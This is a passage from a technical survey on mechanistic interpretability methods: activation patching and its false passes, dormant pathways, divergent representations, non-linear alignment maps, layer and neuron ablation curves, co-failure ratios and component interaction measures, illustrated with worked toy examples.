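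Even a perfect edit might not let a model answer some of MQuAKE's chained questions. *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning* reports that models could not combine two facts learned in separate fine-tuning documents unless they wrote out their reasoning, but could combine them without writing it out if one of the facts came from the original training. The city experiment needed only this easier combination, since the models already knew what people eat in Paris, but about 59% of the cases in MQuAKE's main dataset involve two or more edits. The fine-tuning results may not carry over exactly to ROME and MEMIT, but low scores on cases with multiple edits are weak evidence about how the model stores any single fact.

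*CaKE* (2025) found that ROME edits work less well when a two-step question uses the edited fact in its second step than in its first. The model looks up the second fact in later layers, after it has worked out the first answer. An edit in an earlier layer can fail to affect this lookup, and the model then uses the old fact. Eden Biran and colleagues found that later layers sometimes lack the knowledge needed for the second step. In up to 66% of the two-step questions that a model had got wrong, copying a later activation back into an earlier layer could produce the right answer.

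Together, these findings suggest that some models store the same fact in more than one place, or store it where they can retrieve it for only some questions. This counts against a single store of facts. Two separate lookups could write their results to the same direction in the residual stream, so a shared variable for the country remains possible.

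## When intervention results mislead

Tests that edit a network's weights or activations can give a *false pass*, in which the answers change as predicted although the network doesn't normally compute them that way. They can also give a *false failure*, in which the answers stay the same although the network does use the variable being tested.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that swapping activations along one direction can produce the right answer through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. This false positive requires two directions. A *disconnected* direction varies with the feature of interest but has no effect on later parts of the network. A *dormant* direction can change the output but stays nearly constant on ordinary inputs. Swapping along either one alone does nothing, but swapping along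 their sum can change the answer.

Suppose a layer has two activations, the first disconnected and the second dormant. One input produces (−1, 0) and another produces (1, 0). A researcher copies the value along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 from the first input into the second:

value along v in the source: −1/√2

value along v in the base: 1/√2

change: (−1/√2 − 1/√2) · v = (−1, −1)

edited activation: (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

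The second activation was 0 for both inputs and is now −1, so the output can change. Copying only the first activation would have given (−1, 0), a change that no later layer uses.

The same thing happens in a toy network that takes a number x, computes the three activations (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The second activation is 0 for every input, so the output equals the third activation, x. If a researcher copies the component along the diagonal of the first two activations from the x = 5 run into the x = 1 run, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the third activation.

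Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, on prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". To get the correct answer, "Mary", the model relies partly on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. They looked for this signal with *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to find directions along which swaps have the predicted effect. They ran the search on a block of neurons that earlier research found unimportant for the task, and on the residual stream just after that block. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in logits, each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

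| What the swap replaced | Neuron block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there the researchers removed the part that the three most relevant attention heads don't read. In the neuron block, most of the effect depended on activations that cannot affect the output in an ordinary run. When the researchers gave the block random weights, they even found a direction with a stronger effect. A successful swap of this kind is therefore poor evidence that the block has learned anything about the names.

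Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as ordinary facts about distributed representations. The swap in the neuron block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much of the model's preference between the names the swap removed. A drop in the probability of "Mary" from 50.5% to 50.25% would remove about half of the preference without changing any answer. They had defended this measure by arguing that several components usually supply such a signal together, so a component matters if swapping it removes half of the preference. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers and swaps in the neuron block changed 4%,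 so the two groups agree fairly closely on where the signal is.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing a direction's disconnected part can make the test reject a direction the network uses. In the toy network, the third activation carries x, but removing the disconnected part of its direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that after a swap from 5 into 1 along this vector, the network outputs only 1.8 instead of 5. The output is low because the vector is shorter than the original. Makelov and colleagues define swaps with vectors of length one, and after rescaling, the swap turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the network outputs 5. The misleading diagonal also gives 5 when its disconnected part is removed and the result is rescaled, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network,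 and the example supports neither side.

Wu and colleagues raise a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that change a recalled fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may simply return the source's answer, and that researchers should fit it on many examples and test it on others. In the experiment with names, Makelov and colleagues did test on new names and sentence templates.

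The work on facts also helps explain why ROME edits spread poorly. In a range of layers of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated a ROME edit by intervening along one direction, and the intervention's effect almost vanished when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. So an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

For fan-out, this kind of false pass mainly affects conclusions about where the variable is located. The swap in the neuron block works by writing a position signal into the residual stream, where later heads read it, so a researcher could be right that several queries share a variable but wrong about which component supplies it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because every earlier contribution at that token position passes through it. Researchers can also compare the swap with a swap of the whole component.

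### Activations that no input produces

Dormant pathways are one case of a wider problem, in which an edit produces activations outside the network's normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such activations *divergent* in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin. Enough swaps of single coordinates will produce a point outside every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

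Grant and colleagues found divergence in practice with three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding activations from learned features, and a version of distributed alignment search. The divergence does no harm if later layers ignore it. To show how it can do harm, they built a small network with four activations (a, b, c, d) feeding three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

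unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the unit activations, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two kinds of input. The average activation for class A minus that for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the edit adds this difference to class B activations.

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
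| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to class A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input. The first edit's effect is therefore not evidence of how the network recognises class A.

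The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. With the signal at 0.8, the network still classifies all four ordinary inputs correctly, but it assigns the first edited activation to class C. A researcher who tested the edit only with a weaker signal would find no error. This is one reason to test each edit with several queries and contexts.

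One remedy is to move an edited activation to the nearest point between real class A activations. For both edits that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the answer no longer changes. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that divergence caused the change. But no class A input produces this midpoint either, and the network doesn't classify it as class A. A point between natural activations can be unnatural, so a failure after this correction doesn't prove that the original direction was wrong.

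Grant and colleagues' other remedy adds a penalty to the search for the direction. The penalty grows with the distance between the edited activation and the average of real activations that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In a synthetic task, alignments with less divergence also transferred better to classes left out of the search. Grant and colleagues warn that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is reduced, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

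Divergence can also cause a false failure. For example, a straight edit to the mean of a bell curve widened its spread. On the grid, researchers can check for both kinds of error directly. After an edit that moves the token from the centre to the right edge, the activations should resemble those from an ordinary list of moves that ends at the right edge.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Researchers often transform the activations before a swap and reverse the transformation afterwards, as with the two neurons rotated by 20°. They call this transformation an *alignment map*, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be simple.

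An unrestricted map, like an unrestricted probe, can perform computations that the network doesn't. In the grid example, a complicated map could detect which patterns the moves contained from the rule network's activations, compute the column and row, change the column, and write back the activations that the network would produce for a list of moves ending on the new square. The column, distance and legal moves would then all be right for the new square, so the rule network would pass the consistency test perfectly even though it never computes a position.

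Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. Any algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
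- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is plausible for transformers. Sutter and colleagues show that it almost surely holds for randomly initialised ones, if one ignores rounding. The theorem applies to swaps of values that come from real inputs, the kind researchers normally use. It proves only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps by gradient descent.

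Their first task was a yes-or-no question about two pairs of vectors, where the answer is yes if the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Swaps of the intermediate comparisons became much less accurate in the third layer of a trained network when the maps were linear, but were nearly perfect in every layer when the maps were non-linear. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even in a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

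The second task, the one with Mary and John, used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps gave perfect swaps in randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to these results only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Success with a linear map is therefore better evidence that training has produced the variable.

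The learned maps did not work for every algorithm. For one that first copies one of the input vectors, accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, since the vector seems to be present in the activations.

Restricting maps to linear functions avoids the theorem, but researchers need some reason to think that networks store variables linearly. One reason is that later layers can easily read out linear information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. A test limited to linear maps would miss the variables those recurrent networks store.

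*Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear maps can also produce false passes by combining causally unrelated features into something that imitates the expected variable. More flexible maps raise this risk. For example, one could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. But rotations alone failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility, so the paper still recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, and checking for spurious pathways.

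### Variables that are readable but ineffective

Sometimes a variable is easy to read, but changing it by a large amount has almost no effect on the output. This happens with the disconnected activation in the two-dimensional example.

Huang and Qi (2026), in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, studied a less artificial case. Some language models reason by feeding an internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing words. They compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B that took five such steps with versions that wrote out their reasoning. Huang and Qi tried to change the sentiment, political stance or truthfulness of the answer by adding the average difference between positive and negative examples to the residual stream.

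A probe could read all three properties in both kinds of model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest edit on the political task moved the activations by 13.4 standard deviations in latent reasoning and 11.9 in written reasoning. But it raised the probability of words for the intended stance, minus that of words for the original stance, by 0.02 percentage points in latent reasoning, compared with 2.10 in written reasoning. Across the three tasks, the effect in latent reasoning was 1% to 5% of the effect in written reasoning.

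A movement of 13 standard deviations is far outside the normal range, so divergence may explain part of the failure, but probably not all of it. In Llama-2-7B, the same setting moved the activations by less than two standard deviations on the political task, and steering still changed fewer answers in latent reasoning (17% compared with 25%).

Huang and Qi suggest that the effect gets lost when the model switches from internal vectors to words. In Llama-3.1-8B, word probabilities changed 15 to 24 times as much at this switch as they typically did between latent steps. Written reasoning showed no comparable jump. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. The latent and written models also have different weights, so the difference may not come from the form of reasoning alone.

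An edit can fail for reasons other than the network recovering the old value from the prompt. The network may not use the variable, it may read the variable along a different direction from the probe, or later components may compensate for the change. It helps to narrow these down if researchers choose the direction by how much editing it changes the answer to one query, instead of by how well a probe can read the variable from it. If no edit changes even one answer, the failure is weak evidence against different queries sharing the variable, because the edits may never have reached it.

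### A control protocol

These problems suggest five precautions for any test of fan-out or consistency.

1. Fix the layer, the type of map and the standard for a pass in advance, and start with a linear map. Fit the same type of map to a copy of the network with random weights. If it does equally well there, the result reflects the power of the map and not what the network has learned.
2. Find the direction with some inputs and queries, and score it on others.
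3. Compare the edit with no edit, with random edits of the same size, and with edits towards a wrong target. Liu and Chen ran all three controls in their experiment with colliding discs. An edit that asks for the wrong velocity should not produce the motion that belongs to the right one.
4. Measure how far the edited activations lie from those of ordinary runs, preferably runs in which the variable really has the new value. If only very large edits work, the change may depend on a dormant pathway.
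5. Report side effects along with successes, including changes to independent answers, damage to unrelated tasks, and results that depend on the context.

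## How performance falls as components are removed

In an ablation test, researchers remove more and more of a network's components and plot how its performance falls. They don't need an alignment map or a guess about which direction represents a variable. A heuristic ensemble should decline gradually, because each rule contributes only a little, while a network that depends on one variable should perform well until it loses that variable and then collapse.

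### A vote among rules

The prediction for an ensemble comes from the arithmetic of voting. Suppose that n rules each answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The network outputs the majority answer. For odd n, the majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rules out of n.

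| Rules left | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 101 | 0.98 |
| 51 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 |

Removing the first 50 rules lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and removing the next 26 lowers it by about 8 more. This result depends heavily on the rules making independent errors. If all the rules were wrong on the same 40% of inputs, accuracy would be 60% no matter how many were left.

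### Deleting blocks from image networks

The step from gradual decline to "ensemble" goes back to Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They compared two designs of image classifier. In VGG, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, as the layers of a transformer do:

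yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

Deleting block i of a residual network leaves yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁, so the block's input passes on unchanged. In one experiment, a residual network and a VGG network were trained to sort small images into ten classes, then had parts deleted without retraining. Deleting any one of VGG's 15 layers reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one of the residual network's 54 blocks usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few that reduce the image's resolution did modest damage. After ten random deletions, the residual network's error rate was about 0.2, compared with about 0.06 when complete. After twenty, its performance had dropped severely. Error also rose smoothly as more blocks were shuffled.

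Veit and colleagues count paths to explain why deleting a layer harms a residual network less than it harms VGG. The signal can go through each residual block or around it, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output, and n blocks give 2ⁿ. Deleting one block removes half of the paths. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it. Deleting ten blocks from a residual network with 54 leaves 2⁴⁴ of its 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is a mistake).

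The network can survive this loss, they argue, because short paths matter most. Almost all of the training signal came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks. After d deletions, the share of paths of length x that remain is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

Removing ten of the 54 blocks leaves 34% of the five-block paths but only 1.5% of the 17-block paths. Removing twenty leaves 9% of the five-block paths.

However, the network resembles a vote less than the path count suggests. All 2⁵⁴ paths are built from the same 54 blocks, so their errors can't be independent. The blocks are also non-linear. A block's response to two signals together is not the sum of its responses to each, so the network's output is not a sum of separate path outputs.

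Removing a layer from VGG gives the next layer a kind of input it never received in training, so VGG's collapse isn't evidence that it has one essential variable either. The networks' wiring alone could explain why one curve is steep and the other smooth.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explain the same deletions without an ensemble. They propose that a group of successive blocks refines one estimate of the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the later ones correct it, so deleting a block leaves the estimate slightly worse but still usable. If aᵢᵏ is the estimate of feature i after block k, and Aᵢ is the value it is heading for, their condition is

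E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0

They checked this on 5,000 images in a residual network with four groups of blocks. The average error was close to zero in three groups, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block in all four. The last group tended to underestimate its features. The test covered only one network, but the proposal is a serious alternative to the ensemble interpretation, since a network could refine a single shared variable in this way.

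### Deleting layers from language models

Transformers have the same kind of wiring and also tolerate deletion well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer hardly affected the model's predictions. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models and also swapped neighbouring ones. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Swaps in the middle layers did less harm than deletions, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports the same pattern in an encoder that makes decisions in a single pass. Deleting its first layer changed 70.3% of its decisions, while deleting any one of the next three changed 7.5% to 13.3%.

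Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer matters so much because it finishes converting tokens into vectors, and without it every later layer receives unfamiliar input. This is a more ordinary explanation than the first layer being the one essential part that a unified model should have. They attribute the robustness of the other layers partly to residual connections, and they suspect that GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia partly because it was trained with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons. They also warn that averages over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

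In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered longer and longer stretches of middle layers in Llama 2 and BERT. Performance declined gradually when they skipped, reversed or shuffled the layers, and skipping did the most damage of the three. Performance quickly fell to the level of guessing when they replaced all the layers in the stretch with copies of the central layer. So the middle layers do different jobs, but their order matters surprisingly little. Either separate rules or updates to shared variables could produce this pattern. On the grid, for example, a network could apply a horizontal move to x and a vertical move to y in either order.

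The shape of the curve also depends on how the model was trained. In *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026), the loss of ordinary models jumped as soon as layers were skipped, whereas the performance of models trained with randomly missing layers declined gradually. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), models that gained layers during training tolerated reordered blocks better than models trained at full depth from the start. Training with missing layers can make the decline more gradual without replacing a shared variable with separate rules.

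Performance depends on which layers are removed as well as how many. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA, a model that generates text by filling in masked words. LLaDA kept 94% of its accuracy on school maths problems when no consecutive layers could be skipped, but 40% when they could. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) compared three rules for choosing which layers to remove. With four layers removed, perplexity was 7.9, 8.5 or 10.0, depending on the rule.

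Two measures of performance can give curves of different shapes even when the same layers are removed. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of layers from seven language models, then repaired some of the damage with a little fine-tuning. Accuracy on a four-choice exam stayed nearly flat, then fell sharply to chance when about half of the layers were gone in the Llama 2 models and about 20% in the Qwen models. The loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily through these points.

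Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option scores highest, so the correct option's lead can shrink for a long time before accuracy changes. This probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it. Without the repair, the loss also rose fairly sharply near the points where the exam scores collapsed.

### Removing arithmetic neurons

Layers are coarse units for this test because one layer can contribute to thousands of rules or variables. Nikankin and colleagues instead studied single neurons in Llama 3 8B. They classified 91% of the neurons important for arithmetic by the pattern each responds to, such as "the first number is even".

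They then set all the neurons for one pattern to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fitted the pattern and 100 that did not, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on the others. They say the loss was only partial because several kinds of rule support each answer and some neurons fail to respond to prompts that fit their pattern.

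In a second experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to remove separately for each prompt. They removed the neurons that best matched the patterns in the prompt. As a control, they instead removed the same number of random neurons whose patterns did not fit the prompt. Removing the matching neurons lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage tested.

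The curve is steep largely because of how the neurons were chosen. For neurons that promote answers directly, the sorting procedure also considered how much each one raises the score of the correct answer. Removing the neurons that most raise the score of "158" would also spoil the answer in a model that computed 226 − 68 in one place and used such neurons only to turn the result into the token "158". The control is also weak, because neurons whose patterns don't fit the prompt are probably almost inactive, so zeroing them changes little. Random neurons with the same activity on the prompt would be a better control.

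The first experiment has a smaller effect but is more informative, because it removes the same neurons while varying the prompts and so can show which inputs fail. On average, any two of the four operations share 54% of their combined set of important neurons. Removing shared neurons and checking all four operations on the same pair of numbers would test whether the answers fail together.

Nikankin and colleagues also looked at the intact model's mistakes. Prompts it got wrong had plenty of matching neurons, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support than on prompts it got right. This fits a weighted vote, in which some neurons count more than others.

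### Four networks with two curves

The proposed signature fails even in simple cases. Consider four networks with 101 components each, from which a researcher removes components in random order and averages the results over many orders:

- *Voting rules*: each component is a separate rule, right 60% of the time, and the majority decides.
- *A redundant variable*: the network represents one variable with two possible values. Each component supplies a noisy reading of it that is right 60% of the time, and the network adds the readings and answers from the total.
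- *An essential component*: one component supplies the variable and the other 100 do nothing. Without it, every answer is wrong.
- *Non-overlapping rules*: each component handles its own 1/101 of the inputs, and no other component can answer those inputs.

| Components left | Voting rules | Redundant variable | Essential component | Non-overlapping rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
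| 51 | 93% | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 85% | 85% | 25% | 25% |
| 11 | 75% | 75% | 11% | 11% |

As components are removed, average performance falls along the same curve whether 101 rules vote on an answer or 101 neurons vote on the value of a variable, because the arithmetic is the same. A network with a single shared variable can therefore decline as gradually as an ensemble of heuristics. Later components may also compensate for missing ones (self-repair), which would flatten the network's curve further.

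The other two average curves, for the network with an essential component and the network with non-overlapping rules, also match. In any single run, the first network works perfectly until the essential component is removed, then fails completely. After 50 random removals, this has happened in about half of the runs, so average performance is 50%. The second network fails on about half of the inputs in every run, which gives the same average. Plotting only the averages therefore hides the difference between the two networks.

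Heuristic ensembles and unified world models can both decline either gradually or sharply as components are removed, so a sharp drop is no better as evidence than a gradual decline. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026) removed connections from two ordinary image classifiers, starting with the smallest weights and fine-tuning along the way. In both, accuracy stayed nearly constant at first and then dropped sharply.

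### The order of removal

Researchers commonly choose the order in which to remove components in one of three ways. They use a *random* order to estimate how much a typical component matters. A *ranked* order starts with the most or least important components. For a *targeted* order, they pick components for a particular input or query, as in the second arithmetic experiment.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that image classifiers trained on partly or wholly random labels lost accuracy faster under random removal than classifiers trained on true labels. A network can learn random labels only by memorising them, which amounts to learning a very large set of narrow rules, so the result is the opposite of what we would expect if narrow rules made a network robust. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network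 uses more of its capacity, so a random removal is more likely to remove a component it depends on.

Targeted removal gave the opposite ranking to random removal. When *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) removed the directions that accounted for most of a layer's activity, performance fell most in the networks that had not memorised. These networks apparently relied on fewer directions, which random removal tends to miss but targeted removal takes out immediately.

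*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample, because its networks compute the answer in the same way but have different curves. ("Grokking" is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data.) The networks learned addition modulo 31, in which the sum starts again from 0 after 30. They represent each number as an angle on a circle and add the angles.

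With ordinary training, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer had almost no influence on the next layer. The researchers then trained other networks the same way, except that every neuron in that layer received a learning signal of the same size. These networks used the same method of addition but spread it over nearly all 256 neurons. Their accuracy on new sums was 97.6%, compared with 99.8% for the networks trained the ordinary way.

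| Order of removal | Measure | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Area under the accuracy curve | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Largest outgoing weights first | Area under the accuracy curve | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Most damaging neuron first | Neurons removed before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing weights first | Share removed with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |

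The distributed network looks more robust in the first three rows and much less robust in the last, where the concentrated network can lose its idle neurons without any drop in performance. A researcher who took gradual decline as the sign of an ensemble would therefore change their mind about which network is more ensemble-like when the order of removal changed. The curves mainly reflect how many neurons contribute to the computation. These networks are small and have only one task, but they are sufficient as a counterexample.

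Ranked removal orders also depend on how researchers estimate importance. The most reliable method, which is also the slowest, tests every remaining neuron at each step and cuts the one whose absence harms performance least. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) could remove up to 90% of a small network this way before performance began to drop, while quicker estimates of importance led to much earlier failures. With one of these estimates, the error rose sharply and then returned to zero when the next neuron was removed. Performance doesn't have to fall steadily, because a component can do harm once the components it worked with are gone.

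Researchers must choose what replaces a removed component. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a neuron at its average value did more damage than setting it to zero. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) could not reproduce this in general. The better choice varied with the type of neuron, the training method and the order of removal.

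### Which answers fail together

The average curve discards the most useful information, which is which inputs and queries fail after each removal. Suppose three yes-or-no queries depend only on a variable with two values. One network adds up 101 noisy readings of the variable and answers all three queries from the total. Another answers each query by a vote among its own 101 rules, whose errors are independent. A researcher then cuts every group of 101 readings or rules to the same smaller size.

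| Components left per group | Each query right | All three right, shared variable | All three right, separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| 25 | 85% | 85% | 61% |
| 11 | 75% | 75% | 43% |

No curve for a single query can separate these networks, but the joint results do. The network with a shared variable gets all three queries wrong on the same inputs. The other network's errors fall on different inputs for each query. A simple measure for two queries A and B is

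co-failure ratio = P(A and B both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails))

With 25 components left per group, the ratio is 1 for the separate rules and about 6.5 for the shared variable.

As with edits, differences in difficulty can raise the ratio. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) studied the last blocks of an image network and found that each one corrected many *borderline* examples, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer. Deleting such a block should therefore cause errors on borderline inputs, whether or not they share a variable. Researchers can control for this by comparing inputs on which the intact network favored the correct answer by a similar margin. They also need to record results separately for each input. *BlockDrop* (2017) argues that the best blocks to drop differ from image to image, so a single order of removal for all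 images averages over these differences.

Most of the evidence on language models comes from comparing scores across whole benchmarks. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) deleted single layers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Deleting certain layers sharply reduced scores in maths and programming, while summarisation stayed largely stable. Sun and colleagues likewise found the steepest declines on maths problems and science exam questions.

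Maths and programming could fail together because both require long chains of correct steps, whereas a summary with a few poor words can still score well. Their failing together therefore doesn't show that they depend on something summarisation doesn't need. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves 82% of the problems. If damage lowers the figure to 95% per step, it solves only 36%.

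A more specific test would keep the inputs the same and vary only the query, as in the grid example where x is frozen at 1. All three answers in that example fail on exactly the squares where x is not 1, which shows that the queries share a variable and that the variable is x. Queries that don't depend on x should still be answered correctly. Deleting the first layer of a language model also makes many answers fail together, but only because it disrupts the input to every later layer.

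## Whether component contributions add up

A degradation curve, such as the ones Veit and colleagues drew for image networks, shows the total damage from removing many components, but not whether two of them do the same job, do separate jobs or depend on each other. Researchers test this by ablating the two components separately and then together.

Let D be the loss of performance from an ablation. The *interaction* of components A and B is

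I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

| Arrangement | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Each can cover for the other | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both are needed | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

An interaction of zero means that the components' contributions are *additive*. A positive interaction means that removing either component alone does little damage, but removing both does a lot. A negative interaction means that removing either one alone already causes much of the damage that removing both would cause.

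Additivity alone does not show that a network is a heuristic ensemble. The contributions of separate rules add, but a unified world model can be additive too. The value of I also depends on how researchers measure performance and what they substitute for the missing component.

People use "redundancy" for both positive and negative interactions, which causes some confusion. Backup components are redundant because one of them is enough, which makes I positive. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the word for a negative interaction, where the effects of two ablations overlap. In the medical language model AlphaMed-8B, the separate effects of removing attention heads and selected neurons summed to about 7.6, and removing both together did about 1.8 less damage than that. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses the word the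 same way for a model of biological cells, where ablating related features together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects (median ratio 0.74). Such overlap can arise because B only passes on what A computes, or because both ablations disrupt the same later step, which can fail only once.

### Groups of more than two

Testing pairs can miss a larger group of backups. Suppose any one of three components is enough for the task. Removing one or two of them does nothing, so every pair has an interaction of zero, but removing all three costs 4. The interaction of the whole group is

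I(A, B, C) = D(ABC) − D(AB) − D(AC) − D(BC) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

which is 4 here. The same alternating pattern extends to larger groups, and the damage from removing any group equals the sum of all the interactions within it.

A complete analysis of n components requires measuring each of their 2ⁿ subsets. Twelve attention heads have 4,096 subsets, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Measuring only the pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small would still take 10,296 measurements.

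The interaction of a pair also depends on which other components are still present. Shapley-type measures average over these contexts. They come from game theory, where a player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to a team, taken over the possible teams. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a version whose players are a network's neurons or filters. For a pair, the Shapley interaction index is

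φ(A, B) = Σ w(S) × I(A, B after removing S)

The sum covers every set S of other components, and the weights w(S) add up to the same total for each size of S. Computing the exact index again requires evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets, so researchers usually sample them.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, show that one number per pair can also hide the structure. Their example has three yes-or-no inputs, and the correct output is "yes" only when an odd number of them are "yes". Replacing any of the inputs with random values makes the output wrong half the time, so D is 0.5 for every group of one, two or three. The interaction of a pair is −0.5 while the third input is intact and 0 once it has been replaced, and the Shapley interaction index averages these to −0.25. A related index, Shapley–Taylor, gives each pair zero because it assigns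 the whole effect to the group of three. With either index, the pair scores alone do not show that the task needs all three inputs together.

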